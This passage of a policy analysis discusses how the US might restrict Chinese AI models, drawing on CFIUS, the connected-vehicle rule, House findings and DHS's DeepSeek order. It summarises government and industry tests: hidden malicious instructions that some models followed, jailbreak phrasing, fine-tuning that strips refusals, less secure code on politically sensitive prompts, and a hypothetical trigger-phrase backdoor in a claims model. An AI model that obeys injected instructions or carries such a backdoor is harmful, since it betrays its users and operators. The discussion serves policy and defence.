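
The government is trying to speed up reviews for investors it trusts. Its Known Investor Pilot Program collects information in advance about frequent investors from friendly countries. State funds that repeatedly join AI funding rounds are natural candidates. However, Covington finds that the program requires a lot of work and has not yet made reviews noticeably faster or more predictable.

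Some people would use CFIUS as the template for regulating all AI, as The Wall Street Journal's *To Regulate AI, Follow the Cfius Model* proposes. Case-by-case conditions suit a technology that changes too quickly for fixed rules. But CFIUS takes months to review a single deal and explains almost nothing in public. A regulator that worked this way would struggle to keep up with companies that release several models a year.

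Other proposals focus on the labs' own security. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published in the legal journal Just Security, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must take responsibility for the security of frontier labs instead of leaving it to private business decisions. RAND compared seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants and health care, to study how the government might do this. Its researchers warn that very strict requirements could slow innovation and shut out small firms.

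Security duties of this kind would apply even to a lab with no foreign shareholders, and they would protect it against thieves and dishonest employees as well as investors. They could also make foreign money safer to accept. If a company strictly limits who can copy its weights and keeps logs that an outside inspector can read, a state fund with 2 percent of the shares and an observer on the board can take much less.

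## Import-style rules for foreign AI models

A Chinese AI developer can reach millions of Americans without buying a share in any American company, so CFIUS has nothing to review. The connected-vehicle rule is a closer fit because it restricts products according to who wrote their software. It would be hard to apply to AI models, though, because many Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their learned parameters and run them. While a carmaker knows which supplier sold it a modem, a company can change an open-weight model and sell it under a new name, so its customers may not know who developed it.

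### How American companies use Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the result of a seven-month investigation that focused on three American companies.

Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash put 25 Chinese model families to "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.

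Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

Three companies are too few to show how common this is. The committees also found that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading online library of open models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because automated systems may fetch the same model many times and a whole company can use a single copy. Spending is no better a measure, because neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

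The committees attribute the trend to price, ease of customization and quality. In the ranking they cite, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

The chairmen compare this with Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American phone networks. The comparison is weak on the cost of removal, because replacing a model doesn't require work on cell towers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. The chairmen's argument that a model is harder to trace than equipment is stronger, as Composer 2 shows.

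### What the tests show

The committees also argue that Chinese models can behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. The best public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

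BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* summarizes two of the security tests. In one, testers hid malicious instructions in material the model read during a task, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than the American models to follow them. In the other, testers phrased harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of these requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

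These results show weak safeguards, which any developer might leave through haste or lack of interest, but they do not show that anyone planted a flaw. In a *Nature* paper published the same month, DeepSeek rated the safety of the original R1 as moderate, about the same as an older OpenAI model, and said that a separate filter made the model safer on DeepSeek's own service. A company that downloads the weights does not get that filter and has to supply its own.

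DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. CAISI (2025) measured this by asking the models a set of questions and calculating the share of official talking points they repeated. This matters for a model that summarizes the news or teaches history, but hardly at all for one that handles refunds for Airbnb.

The claim about code is more worrying. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject. The US security company CrowdStrike reported such a result in November 2025, after testing a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1. Serious weaknesses appeared in 19 percent of the model's programs when the prompt had no sensitive words, and in 27 percent when it asked for software for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this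 was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than a deliberate trap. The buyer gets less secure software in either case, and a standard test of coding ability would not reveal the problem.

Later tests suggest that Chinese models differ considerably from one another. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), was possibly harder to hijack or manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But the model would help develop software attacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. Testing can also correct exaggerated fears. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's new model performed significantly worse than the latest frontier models on hacking tasks.

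The committees' most serious evidence on hacking concerns Zhipu's newest model, which an American developer found could build complete software attacks by itself. Someone could spend an estimated $4,400 to lower the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. That danger comes from publishing the weights, since criminals can strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model too. An import rule for American businesses would not stop criminals like the one the House report describes, who broke into South Korean banks and reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

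### Restrictions in force and proposed

On July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and stop buying them. The order became public only in October, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). The department used a 2018 procurement law under which a council of agencies assesses suppliers and recommends exclusions. Separate officials can then issue orders for intelligence agencies, civilian agencies and the military, as Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* explains.

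The order also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek's technology. The department's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own service, which collects personal information and may send it to China. That danger largely disappears when an American contractor runs a downloaded copy of the model, but the order seems to cover the contractor's product anyway. Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions, which ended about four weeks before the order became public. A supplier that first heard of the order in October was therefore too late to ask its customer to request one.

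The department did not say that anyone had stolen federal data through DeepSeek. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security".

| Place | Measure | What it restricts | Date or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | Homeland Security order | DeepSeek and products built with it | Issued July 2026 |
| US Congress | No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | DeepSeek on federal devices | Introduced February 2025 |
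| US Congress | No Adversarial AI Act | All foreign adversaries' models in federal IT systems | Not passed by October 2026 |
| Texas, New York and Virginia | State bans | DeepSeek on state government devices | Early 2025 |
| Australia | Government directive | DeepSeek on government devices | February 2025 |
| Taiwan | Government ban | DeepSeek in public agencies | Early 2025 |
| Italy | Order from the data protection regulator | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data | January 2025 |
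| South Korea | Suspension of new downloads | DeepSeek's app | February to April 2025 |

Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) compares the early American restrictions on DeepSeek to the federal procurement rule against Huawei. The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) describes the No Adversarial AI Act, which the committee's chairman sponsors, as the next step.

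South Korea's measure produced the clearest public evidence of a data flow. Its privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent the text of prompts to a ByteDance affiliate in China without users' consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, and its app returned to South Korean app stores. None of the measures in the table prevents a private company from running a downloaded model for its own purposes.

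### The supply-chain authority

The Commerce Department could go further under its supply-chain authority. In June 2024 it used this authority to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, so the authority covers software sold without hardware. Since 2021, its regulations have listed technology integral to artificial intelligence among the things it may review, but Commerce does not appear to have used the authority against an AI model.

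In July 2026 officials reportedly wanted to limit companies' use of Chinese AI (Cooper 2026, summarizing a CNBC report). By mid-October they had imposed no general ban (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). An interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, Commerce's trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing (Reuters, *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*). Listing DeepSeek would not have stopped Americans from using its models, because the list restricts what they may export to a company. Americans can still download models from Zhipu, which is already on the list.

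The Federal Communications Commission has taken over much of the work of restricting Chinese technology. Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that this raises serious questions about the future of the Commerce Department's supply-chain office. The commission's main tool is its power to approve radio devices, but model weights need no such approval.

A Commerce rule on models would also face a legal problem that the vehicle rule largely avoids. The supply-chain authority rests on an emergency-powers law that forbids the President to regulate the import of "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this limit when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok. A company could argue that freely published weights are informational materials too, and no court appears to have settled the point. The emergency law also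 covers only property in which a foreigner has an interest. A foreign developer that gives its model away under a permissive license usually keeps the copyright, which may count as such an interest. Congress could avoid both problems by passing a separate law, as it later did with TikTok.

### One model, three ways to use it

Suppose an American insurer wants to use a Chinese model to summarize medical claims. It could send the claims to the developer's servers, download the model and run it on computers in Virginia, or buy a claims product from an American software company that fine-tuned (further trained) the same model.

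| | Developer's servers | Downloaded copy | American fine-tuned product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer receive the claims? | Yes | No, in normal use | No, in normal use |
| Can the developer change the model remotely? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the developer cut off the insurer? | Yes | Only from newer versions | Only from newer versions |
| Could the model contain a planted flaw? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though further training may weaken it |
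| Does the insurer know who made the base model? | Yes | Yes | Only if the seller tells it |

When the insurer uses the developer's servers, the developer receives the data and can replace the model overnight without telling anyone. Officials have the same two concerns about cars. A downloaded copy gives the developer neither ability, because the weights are a file of numbers that cannot connect to a network by itself. The committees accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

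The insurer should still download the model in a file format that holds only numbers, because some model packages include ordinary computer code, which can hide malware. It should also limit what the model can do. A model that can browse the web or send email could pass on information if someone tricked it into doing so or its developer had trained it to.

An attacker could exploit a planted flaw without either channel. For instance, a model could approve any claim that contains a certain phrase, and the attacker would only have to write that phrase on a form. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove such a flaw, and someone who doesn't know the trigger cannot easily tell whether it is gone.

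### Copying the vehicle rule part by part

| Part of the vehicle rule | Equivalent for AI models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese communications and driving software | Ban on Chinese models in chosen uses | Models have thousands of uses |
| Exemption for older code | Exemption for models released before a set date | A flaw in an old model stays there |
| Declarations of conformity | Declarations of a model's origin | A company may not know the origin |
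| Licences | Approval of particular models or uses | Too many users to handle one by one |
| Ban on sales and services by Chinese-controlled companies | Ban on access through Chinese companies' servers | Users can get around a block |

*Covered software.* Commerce narrowed the vehicle rule after companies complained that its first list of systems was too broad. A rule for models would need similar limits, and the committees propose some by focusing on federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

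The vehicle rule's exemption for open-source software would be hard to apply to AI models. The rule exempts software only if people can read all of its source code, and nobody can read a model's weights the way they can read code. It also withdraws the exemption when a company modifies the software for its own product without sharing the changes. If a rule for models kept the second condition and counted open weights as open source, Composer 2, an American model built on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, would lose the exemption, while Moonshot's original would keep it. This would penalize the American version even though Moonshot cannot alter it.

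The vehicle rule exempts software written before March 17, 2026, as long as no Chinese-controlled or Russian-controlled company changes it afterwards. This makes sense if the main danger is a malicious update. A similar exemption for AI models would cover nearly every model that American companies had already downloaded, including any with flaws. It would also quickly lose its value. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and another version in September, so a company limited to older models, as DJI is limited to selling its older designs, would soon fall behind.

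*Declarations of origin.* Carmakers and importers of communications hardware must certify that they have not broken the vehicle rule. The draft rule would have made them file a full list of software components, but the Bureau of Industry and Security reduced the filing requirements after hearing from companies. The committees want an "AI bill of materials", a similar list of the models and data behind a product. This list is probably the most useful part to copy, because it would let a buyer like the insurer find out what it is running.

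Such a list depends on honest entries back to the original developer. It also needs a rule for what counts as ancestry, because an American company might train its own model partly on a Chinese model's answers without copying any parameters. The same question applies to Chinese models, since US agencies say leading Chinese developers copied abilities from American models in this way.

The vehicle rule makes the manufacturer or importer apply for a licence. A downloaded model has no importer in that sense, and if every user had to apply, DoorDash alone might need 25 licences. It would be simpler to test a specific version of a model and approve it for everyone who runs it on American computers. Minor uses could be exempted, as in the draft vehicle rule, which allowed small manufacturers, short-term road use and testing without individual approval. DoorDash's $5,000 threshold could serve the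 same purpose, although a cheap model can still do important work.

*Services.* A ban modeled on the one covering Chinese-controlled robotaxi services would stop Chinese companies from offering hosted models or chatbot apps to Americans. This part would be the easiest to justify, because the developer holds the user data and controls the model. It would also be the easiest to enforce, through app stores and payment companies, though users could still reach the services by connecting through another country.

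Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer loses control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For a rule on the use of foreign AI models, the chokepoints would be federal contracts, large cloud providers and the companies that sell AI products to hospitals or utilities.

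### Models that control machines

A foreign model that operates a machine can do physical harm. Some existing US rules already apply to such models, depending on the machine.

A Chinese model that does the whole driving task in a passenger car would count as driving software under the vehicle rule from model year 2027, even if it never contacts China. An American company that fine-tuned the model would probably still need a licence, because the original developer is Chinese. But the same model could legally run a car's voice assistant or a driver-assistance feature that needs constant supervision, because Commerce excluded those systems. It could also drive a heavy truck, which the rule does not cover.

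A Chinese company's flight software would fall under the FCC's drone listing. It is less clear whether the listing covers an American drone steered by an AI model that its maker downloaded from China and retrained in the United States.

Mandatory cybersecurity standards require large American power companies to assess their suppliers and verify that software is genuine. These standards do not ban Chinese models, and they do not cover home inverters, which could affect the grid in large numbers. The committees' proposal to keep Chinese models out of high-risk infrastructure would be stricter for control rooms, but it would need a clear definition of high risk, because a model that drafts maintenance reports should not face the same ban as one that opens circuit breakers.

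The US has specific rules for cars and drones, but no equally specific rule appears to cover warehouse robots in private use. A robot's maker could download a Chinese model that turns camera images into arm movements, and the buyer might never know. The danger to people nearby depends heavily on ordinary safeguards such as limits on speed and force, which work regardless of who trained the model.

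### Open access or restriction

The strongest practical argument for open access is that users have more control over a downloaded model than over a hosted one from any country. Users of two Anthropic models lost access for 18 days in June 2026, but nobody can switch off a copy that runs on a company's own computers. Open weights also let independent researchers examine the model itself, as CrowdStrike did, while outsiders can test a hosted model only by sending it questions.

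Price is a more doubtful argument. Airbnb and DoorDash presumably chose Chinese models because they were good value, but Chinese models are not always cheaper. CAISI's 2025 comparison found an American model that cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best at similar performance. That test is more than a year old, and it did not measure the value of being able to customize a model. A ban would mainly hurt companies that need customization, until American developers offer open-weight models of the same quality.

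Supporters of restriction answer that companies have little reason to weigh national risks. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, expects companies to ignore security problems for a lower initial price. The committees add that Chinese developers sell below cost with state support and that some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, companies that had built their products around these models would have to keep using old versions or pay to switch.

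Montgomery's point holds for flaws that harm people other than the company that chose the model, such as the users of insecure software. Dependence is a weaker reason for a ban, because a company can keep the copy it has while it looks for a replacement. The committees' evidence that the Chinese military uses the same model families adds little, because an army's choice of a model shows only that the model is useful. One of the military projects would run its models on a network cut off from the internet, a precaution an American power company could also take.

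The case for a ban is strongest for hosted services that handle sensitive data and models that can operate critical machines without human checks. For a downloaded model that answers customers' questions, disclosure and testing requirements would address most of the known problems at much lower cost. These requirements would also have to cover American models, because a buyer cannot rule out a planted flaw in those either.
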